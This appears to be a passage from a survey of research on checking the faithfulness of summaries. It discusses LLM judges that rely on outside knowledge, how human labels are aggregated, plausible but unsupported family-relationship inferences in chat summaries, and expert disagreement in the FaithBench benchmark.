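The fourth kind of checker is a general language model. Its prompt contains the source, the summary or one of its sentences, and an instruction to decide whether the source supports that text. The model replies with a label, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. It can combine facts from distant paragraphs without special training, and it can explain what it found.

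For the Goldsmith sentence, a good reply would be that the source places the election "next year" but gives no date from which to work out the year. A bad reply might be that Johnson is mayor and left office in 2016, so the year is correct. Each step is true, but the date he left office comes from the model's training data, not from the source. The task is to check whether D ⊨ s, but the bad reply checks whether D and K together entail s, where K is what the model has learned.

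A judge can make this mistake for much the same reason that summarizers add such details, because its output depends on what it has learned as well as on the prompt, and no separate step keeps the two apart. The mistake is most likely when the added detail is true and well known, which is also when a summarizer is most likely to get it right. What the judge has learned does not support obscure or false details in the same way.

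Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, tested this by taking summaries labeled as correct and adding a short description from Wikidata after a name. In one example, the source reports that police arrested a woman after an incident in Belfast. One summary adds the true description "a city of the United Kingdom" after "Belfast", and another adds the false description "a city in America". The source supports neither description. The benchmark has 1,336 summaries, divided roughly equally between true additions, false additions and no addition.

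The judges had to assign each summary to one of these three classes. Qi and colleagues tried a plain prompt, a prompt to think step by step, and a two-stage method in which the model first checks the source and then looks up whatever is missing. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the three classes.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Step by step | Two-stage lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
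| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Random guessing scored 0.32, as did the classifier from *Hallucinated but Factual!*, and even the best judge was far from reliable. In the Qwen2.5 family, which ranges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, performance rose with model size but levelled off before the largest model.

True additions were the hardest to classify. Most methods recognized false additions well but often misclassified true ones. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step made it label more true additions "no hallucination". Qi and colleagues examined 30 of its errors under this prompt. In 19, GPT-4o labeled the summary free of hallucination, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it treated the added description as coming from the source. In nine, it labeled the addition false for lack of evidence, and in two it made other reasoning errors.

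Two-stage lookup corrected 11 of those 19 errors. Wikipedia had entries for only 55% of the names in the benchmark, so Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o write the background information instead. When GPT-4o was also the judge, the lookup was not a fully independent check, because it compared the summary with text GPT-4o had written from its own knowledge. The improvement may come mainly from having the model compare the summary with the source first, and only then consider whether the addition is true.

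The benchmark is also rather artificial, because every addition is a description placed after a name, which is easier to spot than a year in the middle of a phrase. Some of the starting summaries came from the McGill data, and Qi and colleagues report removing only the false additions from these. Any true additions left in would make some "no hallucination" labels wrong, and a judge that correctly flagged such an addition would be marked wrong.

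These judges are also well behind current models. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested five newer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They compared the models' verdicts with an annotator's labels for individual sentences from 100 summaries and other generated texts. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the dataset. The worst, Llama-3.1-8B, disagreed on as many as 29%. They did not test proprietary models or separate true additions from false ones, so it remains unclear how readily the strongest current judges accept a familiar fact that the source lacks.

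Such mistakes can also affect the data used to test checkers. Tanaka and colleagues used GPT-4o to select articles for annotation, keeping all three models' summaries of an article if it judged at least one unfaithful. People then assigned the labels. But they would never have seen an article if GPT-4o accepted the additions in its summaries and found nothing else unfaithful.

### When human labels overlook one error

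Researchers rank checkers by how well they agree with human labels, which usually apply to a whole summary. Under the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if every sentence is. Suppose a summary has two faithful sentences, each labeled 1, and one unfaithful sentence, labeled 0. By that definition the summary scores 0, the lowest of the three labels. The mean is 0.67, though, and someone who judges by general impression might well call the summary faithful.

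Zhang and colleagues tested which rule better matches human labels. The five judges labeled every sentence in four benchmarks. The team then combined each judge's labels under both rules and calculated which result correlated better with the human label for the whole text. They also reviewed summaries that people had labeled faithful but that contained at least one sentence that all five judges had flagged. An annotator compared those sentences with the source for up to 25 such summaries per benchmark.

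| Benchmark | Judges for which the mean fits better | Human-approved texts with flags from all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

On HaluEval, the labels from Qwen3-32B correlated with the human labels at 0.47 when averaged and 0.39 under the strict rule. The evidence is weaker on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, where several differences are tiny. Zhang and colleagues point out that a small difference does not prove that the labels are strict. In their simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the difference was only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels followed the averaging rule.

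The result could also come from mistakes by the judges. One false alarm reduces the strict score of a good three-sentence summary from 1 to 0, but it reduces the mean only to 0.67. Enough false alarms could therefore make the mean fit better even if the annotators had been perfectly strict. To see how much error the test can tolerate, Zhang and colleagues start with a perfect judge and strict annotators. The strict score then has a correlation of exactly 1 with the human label. For summaries of M sentences, each faithful with probability p, the correlation ρ for the mean satisfies

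ρ² = M pᴹ⁻¹ / (1 + p + … + pᴹ⁻¹)

With three sentences and p = 0.9, ρ is about 0.95, so the strict score is slightly ahead. They calculated that a judge could be wrong on up to 17.5% of sentences in AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% in AggreFact-Other before this order reversed. For the other two benchmarks, the strict score stayed ahead at any error rate below 50%. All five judges were within these limits.

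That makes judge error a less likely explanation, but the check is weaker on AggreFact-Other. The annotator marked 54% of the sentences in that sample as unclear or as fragments, leaving only 28 from which to estimate the error rates. This benchmark also consists largely of claims and answers to questions, not summaries. The calculation assumes that a judge's errors are independent of each other and equally likely in both directions.

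The manual review is more direct evidence. Annotators confirmed that 61 of 78 flagged sentences across the four benchmarks were unfaithful, so people had approved a fair number of texts with real errors. However, the annotators were the paper's own authors, and they labeled only flagged sentences, so they could probably guess the judges' verdict. In HaluEval, many of the errors were website text that had leaked into CNN and Daily Mail reference summaries, which has little to do with how people weigh an unsupported detail.

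The review also doesn't show why people approved these texts. They may have noticed an error and forgiven it, or missed it, which is easy in a long summary. They may also have counted background knowledge as support for an addition like "2016". All three explanations would produce the same label, but only forgiving a noticed error is averaging in the ordinary sense.

When a one-sentence BBC summary is scored as a single unit, the strict rule and the mean give the same result. But the Goldsmith sentence makes at least four claims, about the candidate, the party, the office and the year. If those four claims are scored separately and only the year lacks support, the strict score is 0 and the mean is 0.75. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test on individual claims, using two datasets in which people had labeled each sentence. The mean fitted the human labels better in all ten comparisons.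 The manual review was less favourable this time. It confirmed an error in nine of the 20 approved sentences in which all five judges had rejected some claim. In the other 11, either the judges were too strict or the program that split the sentences had misrepresented them.

A checker's reported accuracy measures its agreement with human labels, so labeling errors can distort it. Suppose people labeled 100 summaries faithful but overlooked one unsupported detail in each of ten, and correctly labeled another 100 unfaithful. A perfect checker rejects those ten and gets a balanced accuracy of 95%, while a checker that misses only those ten details gets 100%. If two checkers are only a few points apart, the one with the lower score may therefore be better at finding additions.

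QAGS, QAFactEval and the simpler version of SummaC also average their scores, so one bad sentence or answer among many good ones has only a limited effect. To test QAGS, Wang and colleagues took a majority vote of human labels on each sentence, then averaged the results over the summary. Averaging the labels is a reasonable way to measure how much of a summary the source supports, but it does not test whether a checker can find a single detail missing from the source. Labels for each sentence, like those of Tanaka and colleagues, make an isolated error harder to overlook, though annotators still have to decide whether a year they know to be correct counts as supported if the source omits it.

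## Family ties inferred from chat: plausible guesses in dialogue summaries

Ramprasad and colleagues open with the chat in which Greg and Betsy argue over who will collect Johnny from kindergarten. Several cues support GPT-4's description of Johnny as "their son", but most would also fit other families.

| Cue in the chat | What it suggests | What else would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Greg calls Betsy "honey" | They are a couple | A couple raising a child from an earlier relationship |
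| Betsy asks "What about Johnny?" without explaining who he is | They both look after him regularly | Grandparents, foster parents, an uncle and aunt |
| Tuesdays are Greg's days at the kindergarten | They take turns collecting him | Any two people who share the care of a child |
| Greg asks whether Betsy could "pick him up" | Johnny is a boy | Nothing else |

The cues are stronger together. A couple who take turns collecting a child from kindergarten are usually the child's parents, so "their son" is a good guess. Ramprasad and colleagues call this kind of addition a *circumstantial inference*, because the conversation makes it plausible but no line establishes it.

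The summary also doesn't need the inferred family tie. To follow the quarrel, a reader has to know that Greg and Betsy are both responsible for Johnny, which the arrangement about Tuesdays already establishes. The summary could read, "Greg and Betsy argue over who will collect Johnny from kindergarten."

### Why speakers leave the relationship out

Ramprasad and colleagues explain such gaps with Grice's maxim of quantity. Greg and Betsy both know who Johnny is, so neither has a reason to say. Researchers have traditionally counted a summarizer's guess at such shared knowledge as an inconsistency, but Ramprasad and colleagues argue that it may be reasonable when the conversation is casual. They add that a model's guess at a patient's diagnosis would matter far more.

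Their second example is less convincing. Peyton complains about having asked Cameron for a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The model's summary calls Peyton "their daughter". Ramprasad and colleagues suggest that Cameron uses "Honey" because both speakers know that Peyton is Cameron's daughter. But Greg uses the same word to Betsy, which suggests that they are a couple, and Peyton could be Cameron's partner too. The video game makes a child somewhat more likely, though many adults also play them. Peyton can also be a boy's name, so "daughter" is a guess about sex as well as parentage.

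The maxim does not help to choose between these readings. If the speakers' silence about their relationship counts as one piece of evidence and the other cues as another, Bayes's rule gives:

P(daughter | chat) / P(partner | chat) = [P(daughter) / P(partner)] × [P(cues | daughter) / P(cues | partner)] × [P(silence | daughter) / P(silence | partner)]

Neither a daughter nor a partner would remind the other person of their relationship, so the last ratio is close to 1 and the omission barely changes the odds. It does suggest that Peyton and Cameron know each other well. Whether "daughter" or "partner" is more likely depends on the other cues and on how common each relationship is in such chats, which a model learns largely from its training text.

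Grice's account is also difficult to apply here because Greg and Betsy never shared any knowledge. Their chat comes from SAMSum, a dataset of more than 16,000 conversations, and Gliwa, Mochol and colleagues (2019) explain in *SAMSum Corpus* that one linguist wrote both sides of each. The account can still apply if the writers reproduced the habits of real conversation, which they probably did fairly well. Gliwa and colleagues asked them to write the kind of messages they send every day, and two linguists both judged 94% of a sample of 50 chats to be realistic and possible to summarize.

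The human summaries in this dataset can be more cautious than GPT-4's. In one chat, Blair reminds Chuck that they are seeing "the wedding planner" after work. Most readers will assume the two are getting married, but the human summary mentions only the meeting and the restaurant's good tagliatelle.

### What the annotators marked

Ramprasad and colleagues took dialogues from SAMSum and from DialogSum, a collection of spoken conversations. They asked the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a much smaller model from Stanford, to summarize them without showing either model any examples. They chose dialogues for which earlier benchmarks had annotated summaries from BART and other models trained on summarization data.

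Two linguists with experience of fact-checking marked the shortest passages that misrepresented the dialogue or lacked support in it. Their agreement, measured as pairwise F1, was 66.94%:

F1 = 2 × (material both marked) / (material A marked + material B marked)

If each annotator had marked 100 words, they would have had about 67 in common. Unlike kappa, this measure doesn't correct for chance agreement, but chance matters less here because most of a summary is unmarked.

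The instructions may explain some of the disagreement. They exempted common knowledge and logical inferences but required annotators to mark additions that relied on "external facts or deductions". An annotator could therefore treat "their son" as a logical inference and leave it alone, or treat it as a deduction and mark it. The exemption for common knowledge is no clearer, since one of the published errors is adding "Joe" to "Biden".

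One of the paper's authors, also a linguist, then sorted the marked passages into categories.

| Category | In the dialogue | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstantial inference | Cameron calls Peyton "Honey" | Peyton is Cameron's daughter |
| World knowledge | A speaker will vote for "Biden" | The speaker will vote for Joe Biden |
| Logical error | Jane wants to meet at 4:30 instead of 5 | Jane suggests meeting later |
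| Referential error | Person 2 asks for a call or an email | Person 1 invites the call or email |
| Figurative misreading | Alyssa is sarcastic about Fergie's national anthem | Alyssa likes it |

A sixth category covers nonsensical text, such as a model repeating its instructions. Of the five in the table, only circumstantial inference and world knowledge consist of extrinsic additions. Nobody repeated the sorting independently, so it is unknown how often a second linguist would have put the same passages under circumstantial inference.

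### Shares of errors and shares of summaries

About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one inconsistency. That rate was lower than for any of the older models, but Ramprasad and colleagues contrast it with the rate below 5% that earlier research found for GPT-3 on news. Alpaca did worse than BART overall, and the combined rate for GPT-4 and Alpaca was over 30%.

Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca, compared with 1% of BART's. Logical errors made up over half of BART's errors, but only about 17% of those by GPT-4 and Alpaca. Errors about who did or said what were similarly common in both groups. BART's were almost always mistakes about what a pronoun or noun referred to, whereas GPT-4 and Alpaca more often attributed a statement to the wrong person.

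The 38% is the share of errors, not summaries, that were circumstantial guesses like "their son". If each inconsistent GPT-4 summary had exactly one error, and 38% of those errors were circumstantial, about 9% of GPT-4's summaries would contain such a guess. The actual figure could be higher, because some summaries have several errors and the 38% combines GPT-4 with Alpaca, but it cannot exceed 23%, the share of GPT-4 summaries that were inconsistent.

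GPT-4 and Alpaca must have made more circumstantial inferences than BART did. A drop in other errors cannot explain much of the category's rise from 1% to 38% of the total. Without any new circumstantial inferences, that rise would require all other errors to fall about sixtyfold, and GPT-4 and Alpaca still made far too many for that.

However, the comparison depends on who marked the errors. For BART, Ramprasad and colleagues sorted passages that annotators for earlier benchmarks had marked under different instructions. If those annotators accepted plausible guesses about families, BART's total would not include them. One of the benchmarks had a category for content from outside the source, so its annotators were at least looking for additions. The gap is also large enough that it probably reflects a real difference between the models. BART had learned from reference summaries like the one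 about Blair and Chuck, while GPT-4 and Alpaca were given only a general request for a summary.

### Whether checkers catch the guess

Ramprasad and colleagues then tested automatic checkers on these summaries, including SummaC, which checks entailment between sentences, and QAFactEval, which uses question answering. They also tested ChatGPT with a direct yes-or-no prompt and with two prompting methods of their own.

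Both of their methods first prompt the model to list unsupported passages, then to rate how well the dialogue supports each one, from 1 to 5. Any passage rated below 5 counts as unsupported, so even a well-supported guess rated 4 would be flagged. The simpler method uses one general prompt to find the passages. The other uses a separate prompt for each error category, and its prompt for circumstantial inference describes details that speakers leave out because both already know them. The scores below are balanced accuracies, and each prompt included four worked examples.

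| Checker | Summaries by older models | Summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC, highest score then average | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| SummaC with a trained layer | 51.2% | 46.9% |
| QAFactEval | 45.0% | 39.8% |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 72.1% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT, one prompt to find passages | 72.2% | 64.8% |
| ChatGPT, one prompt per category | 75.6% | 70.3% |

The low scores for SummaC and QAFactEval are suspicious. QAFactEval scored 39.8% on the GPT-4 and Alpaca summaries, where random guessing would get 50%, so reversing all its verdicts would have raised its score to 60.2%. Ramprasad and colleagues write that they classified scores above a threshold as nonfactual, but a high score from either checker means that the source supports the summary. They may only have misdescribed the rule. If they applied it as written, the table is weak evidence of how well these checkers handle dialogue.

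The prompted checks did worse on the newer summaries than on the older ones, but separate prompts for each error category recovered much of the loss. Ramprasad and colleagues report that these prompts notably improved the detection of circumstantial inferences. A model asked only to find unsupported passages may miss "their son" because the phrase reads so naturally, while a prompt that describes such guesses tells it to look for them. The prompts also had the advantage of using the same categories as the linguist who sorted the errors.

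Finding the exact words remained hard. On the GPT-4 and Alpaca summaries, the best method reached an F1 of 33.2%, about half the agreement between the two human annotators. It found 31% of what the annotators had marked, and 36% of what it flagged matched their annotations.

### Newer models and other conversations

Later studies cover newer models and more kinds of conversation, though they classify errors differently. Zhou and colleagues compared 28 models, using SAMSum and DialogSum for the everyday chats. The table gives the share of facts in a summary that their automatic judge marked as unsupported.

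| Model | Everyday chat | Customer service | Healthcare | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1% | 3.9% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.2% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 4.4% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 4.2% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

Of the 28 models, 25 did worst on everyday chat, and the other three, all small, did worst on screenplays. The percentages look far better than GPT-4's 23%, but they count facts rather than summaries. If each fact in a ten-fact summary has a 6.9% chance of being unsupported, about half of such summaries will have at least one unsupported fact. Errors probably cluster in certain summaries, which would lower that figure.

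All 28 models did worse on chats than on customer service conversations. Length does not explain the difference, since both are short. The chats average 215 tokens (words or parts of words) and the customer service conversations 266, and nearly all are between two people. One explanation, based on Grice's maxim, is that friends and relatives can leave unsaid a great deal that a customer and an agent, as strangers, have to spell out. Slang and joking could also contribute, and Zhou and colleagues did not count circumstantial inferences separately, so their results are consistent with this explanation but do not confirm it.

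Some of the facts counted as unsupported may be mistakes by the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose balanced accuracy against human labels was 87%. If it wrongly rejected 3% of supported facts, those errors would account for over 40% of GPT-5's figure for chats. Its error rate must have been lower for meetings, where it rejected only 1.8% of GPT-5's facts in total. To explain the gap between chats and meetings, it would have to wrongly reject a larger share of supported facts in chats, perhaps because chat summaries contain more debatable inferences.

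Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, come closer to Ramprasad and colleagues' categories. Their annotators examined 192 summaries by Llama-3.3-70B of conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Three of their ten labels apply to additions:

- *Extrinsic conversation* is for something a speaker never said, such as a side of greens in a request for a steak and mushroom recipe.
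- *Extrinsic context* is for an outside explanation, such as that someone wanted the recipe "probably because they were hungry".
- *Speaker identity bias* is for an assumption about who a speaker is, such as "she" for a person whose sex is unknown.

"Their daughter Peyton" would need at least two of these labels, since Peyton's sex is an assumption about identity and the parent-child relationship is closer to outside context.

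At least one hallucination appeared in 70.3% of the summaries. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 23%, because the type of conversation was different and the annotators looked for each type of error separately. The additions tended to come at the end of a summary, where the model often added its own comment.

Ramnath and colleagues found no speaker identity bias, probably because the speakers' only names were "Human" and "Assistant". They did see it in a preliminary look at other datasets, including SAMSum. Their study shows that a newer model still adds explanations the speakers never gave, but it cannot show whether newer models still guess at family ties, because conversations with an assistant offer few opportunities to do so.

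The newer checkers also struggled with extrinsic conversation. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had balanced accuracies of only 63% and 65% on it, compared with about 73% each on extrinsic context. When Ramnath and colleagues asked about hallucination in general, listing the specific error types in the prompt raised Claude's accuracy by three points and GPT-5's by one, but lowered Llama-3.1-70B's by more than three. Ramprasad and colleagues got a much more consistent benefit from separate prompts. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports that models detect hallucinations less accurately in dialogue summaries than in answers to questions, and that errors in relations are harder to detect than errors in entities.

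### Plausibility as a matter of degree

A yes-or-no label treats "their son" and "their daughter" alike, although the cues for Johnny are much stronger. In *SocialNLI*, Deo, Sanders and Van Durme (2025) use a sliding scale instead. They collected 1,400 inferences that language models had drawn from dialogues in the television series *Friends*, chosen for their sarcasm and irony, and asked crowd workers to rate each inference from "0% true" to "100% true".

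They also had models estimate the same plausibility. A model writes one argument for the inference and one against it, then gives each argument a score between 0 and 1. If s⁺ is the score for the supporting argument and s⁻ the score for the opposing one, the estimate is:

P = s⁺(1 − s⁻) / [s⁺(1 − s⁻) + (1 − s⁺)s⁻]

Suppose, using invented scores, that a model rates the arguments that Johnny is "their son" at 0.9 for and 0.3 against, and the arguments that Peyton is "their daughter" at 0.6 for and 0.5 against. The first relationship then comes out at 95% and the second at 60%. A summarizer could state that Johnny is their son, but leave out Peyton's relationship or qualify it with "apparently".

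The models that Deo and colleagues tested could not make this distinction reliably. The models' estimates correlated with the human ratings at 0.15 for GPT-4o, the best of the six, and −0.14 for DeepSeek-V3. The test was hard because the human ratings averaged 86%, which left little room to separate good inferences from better ones. Deo and colleagues also acknowledge that they had few repeated ratings of the same inference, so some of the mismatch may come from individual workers' judgment.

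## FaithBench: where expert annotators disagree

*FaithBench* is a good test of whether specialists with written definitions agree better about additions than the crowd workers Deo and colleagues relied on. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) had 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, mark unsupported passages in summaries by ten language models. Many of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells hallucination-detection software. Their preprint (2024) covers 660 summaries and the published version covers 750. The figures below come from the published version unless otherwise stated.

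### The four labels

A summary with nothing wrong is *consistent*. Annotators give any other passage one of three labels:

- *Benign*: the passage is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it, and a reader would accept or even welcome it.
- *Questionable*: people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all.
- *Unwanted*: it is clearly a hallucination and not a benign one. An *intrinsic* one contradicts the source, while an *extrinsic* one is neither supported by the source, nor inferable from it, nor true.

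"Extrinsic" is narrower here than in Maynez and colleagues' work, because a true addition normally counts as benign. Bao and colleagues gave their annotators short examples:

| Source | Summary | Label |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden visited Japan today | Joe Biden was in Japan today | Benign |
| A university's students come from 90 nations, and 23% are minorities | The university has a diverse student body | Benign |
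| The train was 2 hours 45 minutes late | The train was almost 3 hours late | Questionable |
| I ordered a pizza | The pizza is yummy | Unwanted, extrinsic |
| I ate the pizza | I tossed away the pizza | Unwanted, intrinsic |

By these definitions, "2016" in the London election summary would probably be benign. So would "won the Masters", at least for an annotator who knows about the green jackets. "Their son" could be benign or questionable, depending on how obvious the annotator finds it.

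The labels can overlap. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage that claims water has a smell and a summary that calls water odorless. Like "RNA" in a summary of the vaccine passage, "odorless" is true but unfaithful. It is unwanted because it contradicts the passage, but it could also be benign because world knowledge supports it. An annotator has to decide whether a reader would welcome the correction, and readers differ on that.

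### Choosing summaries that divide the checkers

Bao and colleagues took their material from the original version of Vectara's public leaderboard, which ranks language models by how often they hallucinate in summaries. About 27% of the leaderboard's passages come from the BBC data that Maynez and colleagues annotated. The leaderboard's makers wrote some passages to trick the models. One of these passages mentions "Hourglass", a song by the duo Disclosure, and then an album of the same name by James Taylor. In its summary, GPT-4o placed the song on Taylor's album.

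Programs already catch obvious hallucinations, so Bao and colleagues looked for summaries on which five checkers disagreed. They kept 115 passages for which the checkers disagreed on at least seven of the ten models' summaries.

A pilot with 30 summaries then showed that many of the sports passages required knowledge of European sports terms that the annotators lacked, and that many other passages were garbled. Bao and colleagues inspected all the passages and removed the affected ones, leaving 80, then later dropped five more that contained stray captions or advertisements. In all, they removed about a third of the disputed passages, though it is unclear how many were about sport.

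Discarding the sports passages was a sensible way to get reliable labels, but it removed some of the best evidence about background knowledge. The Jack Nicklaus summary poses the same problem as those passages, because a reader who has never heard of the green jackets cannot tell whether "won the Masters" was inferred or invented. The agreement figures mostly describe passages that the annotators knew enough to judge. Agreement would probably be lower among ordinary readers of sports reports, since not all of them follow the sport.

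### What discussion repaired

Two or, in most cases, three annotators read each summary. They marked each suspect passage, labeled it and wrote down their reason. A browser tool highlighted the source sentences closest in meaning to the words they had selected. They worked alone in the first round. In the second they discussed their differences, and Bao and colleagues encouraged them to keep any label they were confident in.

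First-round agreement was as low as 0, no better than chance. These are the values of Krippendorff's alpha after discussion, with each annotator's most severe label standing for the whole summary:

| Labels compared | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent, unwanted | 0.748 | 0.749 |
| The same, with benign included | 0.679 | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign, questionable, unwanted | 0.58 | 0.582 |

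The two versions describe the middle figure differently. In the preprint, benign is merged with consistent, while in the published version it is a separate third label. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose two annotators label 100 summaries as follows:

| Labels | Summaries |
|---|---|
| Both unwanted | 40 |
| Both consistent | 25 |
| Both benign | 5 |
| One unwanted, one consistent | 8 |
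| One unwanted, one benign | 10 |
| One consistent, one benign | 12 |

Alpha is 0.77 if every summary that either annotator called benign is excluded, 0.64 if benign is merged with consistent, and 0.51 if the three labels stay separate. If the preprint's description is right, the drop from 0.75 to 0.68 comes from summaries that one annotator found harmless and another found unacceptable. Under the published description, some of the drop may come from annotators who agreed that a detail was harmless but disagreed about whether it was a hallucination, and that disagreement matters less. The figure is identical in both versions although the dataset grew by 90 summaries, so perhaps only the wording changed.

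Bao and colleagues attribute the low first-round agreement to the fact that even experienced professionals miss hallucinations. This probably explains much of the disagreement. An annotator who overlooked a wrong date has no reason to defend the original label once somebody points it out, and agreement on the clear cases was fairly high after discussion. But agreement was still much lower when the questionable label was included. Most oversights should have come to light by then, so the remaining disagreement was probably about how far a summary may go beyond its source.

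Discussion may also have hidden some differences in annotators' standards. The two or three people who shared a batch of summaries could have agreed on one rule about, say, first names, while another group agreed on a different one. Agreement would then be high within each batch even though the labels were inconsistent across the dataset. Having a second team label the same summaries independently would reveal this.

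### Why careful annotators differ

The examples in FaithBench illustrate at least five reasons for disagreement, and discussion helps with some much more than others.

Disagreements caused by oversight are the easiest to fix. According to one source, the actress Sheryl Lee completed the *Twin Peaks* revival in 2016, with 2017 in brackets after the title. According to the summary, she reprised her role in 2017. An annotator reading quickly could easily miss the difference between the filming and release dates. Differences in knowledge are also fairly easy to resolve, because an annotator who doesn't know a sports term can look it up.

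Ambiguous wording is harder to resolve. One example labeled questionable changes "Last August" to "the August of last year". In November 2024, "last August" could mean August 2024 or August 2023, and annotators can't determine which one the writer meant by discussing the phrase.

Readers of the late train example can agree on the length of the delay and still disagree about whether rounding it is acceptable. Most would accept "nearly three hours" for 2 hours 45 minutes, but someone whose compensation depends on the exact delay might not.

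The fifth reason is that FaithBench's instructions did not specify how much a reader could be expected to know. Annotators had to mark anything the source did not support, and were warned not to confuse "faithful" with "factual". Bao and colleagues justify labeling the added first name in "Joe Biden" benign by assuming that most people know the current US president's first name, but Biden was no longer president when the published version appeared in April 2025. Ramprasad and colleagues counted the same addition as an error.

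Even the published examples are hard to reconcile. In one, the source reports 77,984 confirmed "cases" across China and more than two dozen other countries by 22 February 2020, and the summary calls them cases of "the disease". The annotators labeled this addition unwanted and extrinsic because nobody could infer it with certainty. In another, the source names the director and writers of *Finding Dory*, and the summary calls it a film. The annotators labeled this benign because a reader could infer it or confirm it from general knowledge. But general knowledge also confirms that the early 2020 cases were of a disease, so by FaithBench's definition that addition should be benign too. Ding and colleagues try to remove this vagueness with a separate label for sentences that need outside knowledge.

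### Testing whether disagreement is noise

If disagreement were only noise, additional judgments would cluster around a single answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on entailment. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets, including the caption data of Bowman and colleagues. Fifty crowd workers rated each pair on a slider from definitely false to definitely true, with the middle for sentences that might be either. After removing unreliable workers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They also adjusted for differences in how workers used the slider.

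For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest. The first was a single bell curve, which represents one true answer plus noise. The second was a mixture of bell curves:

p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + … + wₖN(x; μₖ, σₖ²)

Here x is a rating, and each N is a bell curve with its own centre μ, width σ and share w of the ratings. The fitting procedure set the number of curves, which could be just one. Extra curves that only captured chance patterns would not help predict the ten ratings set aside.

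One curve was enough for most pairs. But for 20%, a second curve accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings, and the extra curves generally improved the predictions. The answer for one such pair depended on whether swatting is necessarily forceful, and for another on whether what somebody "confesses" must be true.

An average hides this kind of split. If half the readers of the kindergarten chat were almost certain that Johnny is "their son" and the other half thought the chat did not establish this, the mean would suggest a moderate confidence that none of them has. The probabilities from an entailment model are no substitute for the spread of human ratings. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that BERT's probabilities matched that spread poorly, even on pairs where BERT chose the most common answer.

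The 20% only approximates the share of pairs with two opposing opinions, because ratings can cluster at one end of a slider, and two bell curves may fit that lopsided pattern better than one. The workers also had only brief instructions and never discussed their answers, unlike FaithBench's specialists. Still, the results are good evidence that some disagreement persists no matter how many people give ratings.

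In a second experiment by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, raters disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for two single words to 0.41 for two sentences and 0.56 for a full paragraph and a sentence. For example, people mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. When they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that it ruled out picnicking, while a smaller group remained neutral.

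Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that a longer text gives people more chances to draw on world knowledge and guess at the writer's intentions. Fatigue from reading longer texts could also increase the variance, but it should scatter the ratings rather than split them into groups, and the measure of splitting doubled between words and sentences. It did not rise significantly after that, so the evidence about full paragraphs is weaker. People who check summaries always work with a longer text, and this experiment gives little reason to expect that showing them more of it will settle their differences.

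Researchers have argued since the first PASCAL benchmark about whether stricter instructions would help. According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, Zaenen and colleagues wanted a precise rule for how much world knowledge to allow, while Manning wanted the task to feel natural to untrained people and programs to learn the inferences people really make. A precise rule would make labels easier to repeat but might forbid additions that nearly every reader accepts. Natural judgments are closer to what readers accept, but they include the readers' disagreements. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski prefer natural judgments and want programs to predict the whole range of human answers instead of a single label.

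### How the boundary changes the ranking

FaithBench's rankings use a single label for each summary, the most severe one that any annotator gave, so one person can decide the result. Maynez and colleagues required all three annotators to agree, so the same disagreement would raise the hallucination rate in FaithBench and lower it in their BBC study.

The table shows the share of each model's 75 summaries that count as hallucinated under three definitions, with the model's rank in brackets.

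| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% (1) | 53.3% (1) | 66.7% (2) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0% (2) | 53.3% (1) | 61.3% (1) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.0% (3) | 54.7% (3) | 68.0% (3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% (3) | 61.3% (4) | 82.7% (7) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3% (5) | 66.7% (6) | 77.3% (5) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% (6) | 64.0% (5) | 69.3% (4) |
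| Phi-3-mini | 65.3% (7) | 74.7% (7) | 80.0% (6) |
| Command-R | 68.0% (8) | 84.0% (10) | 92.0% (10) |
| Mistral-7B | 69.3% (9) | 77.3% (8) | 84.0% (8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3% (10) | 78.7% (9) | 85.3% (9) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third when only unwanted additions count but falls to seventh when benign ones count too. In the *FaithBench* preprint, it falls from fourth to seventh. In 16 of Claude's 75 summaries, a benign addition was the worst thing any annotator found, more than for any other model. Someone choosing between Claude and Gemini 1.5 Flash might prefer Claude if they want helpful background and Gemini if they want nothing from outside the source.

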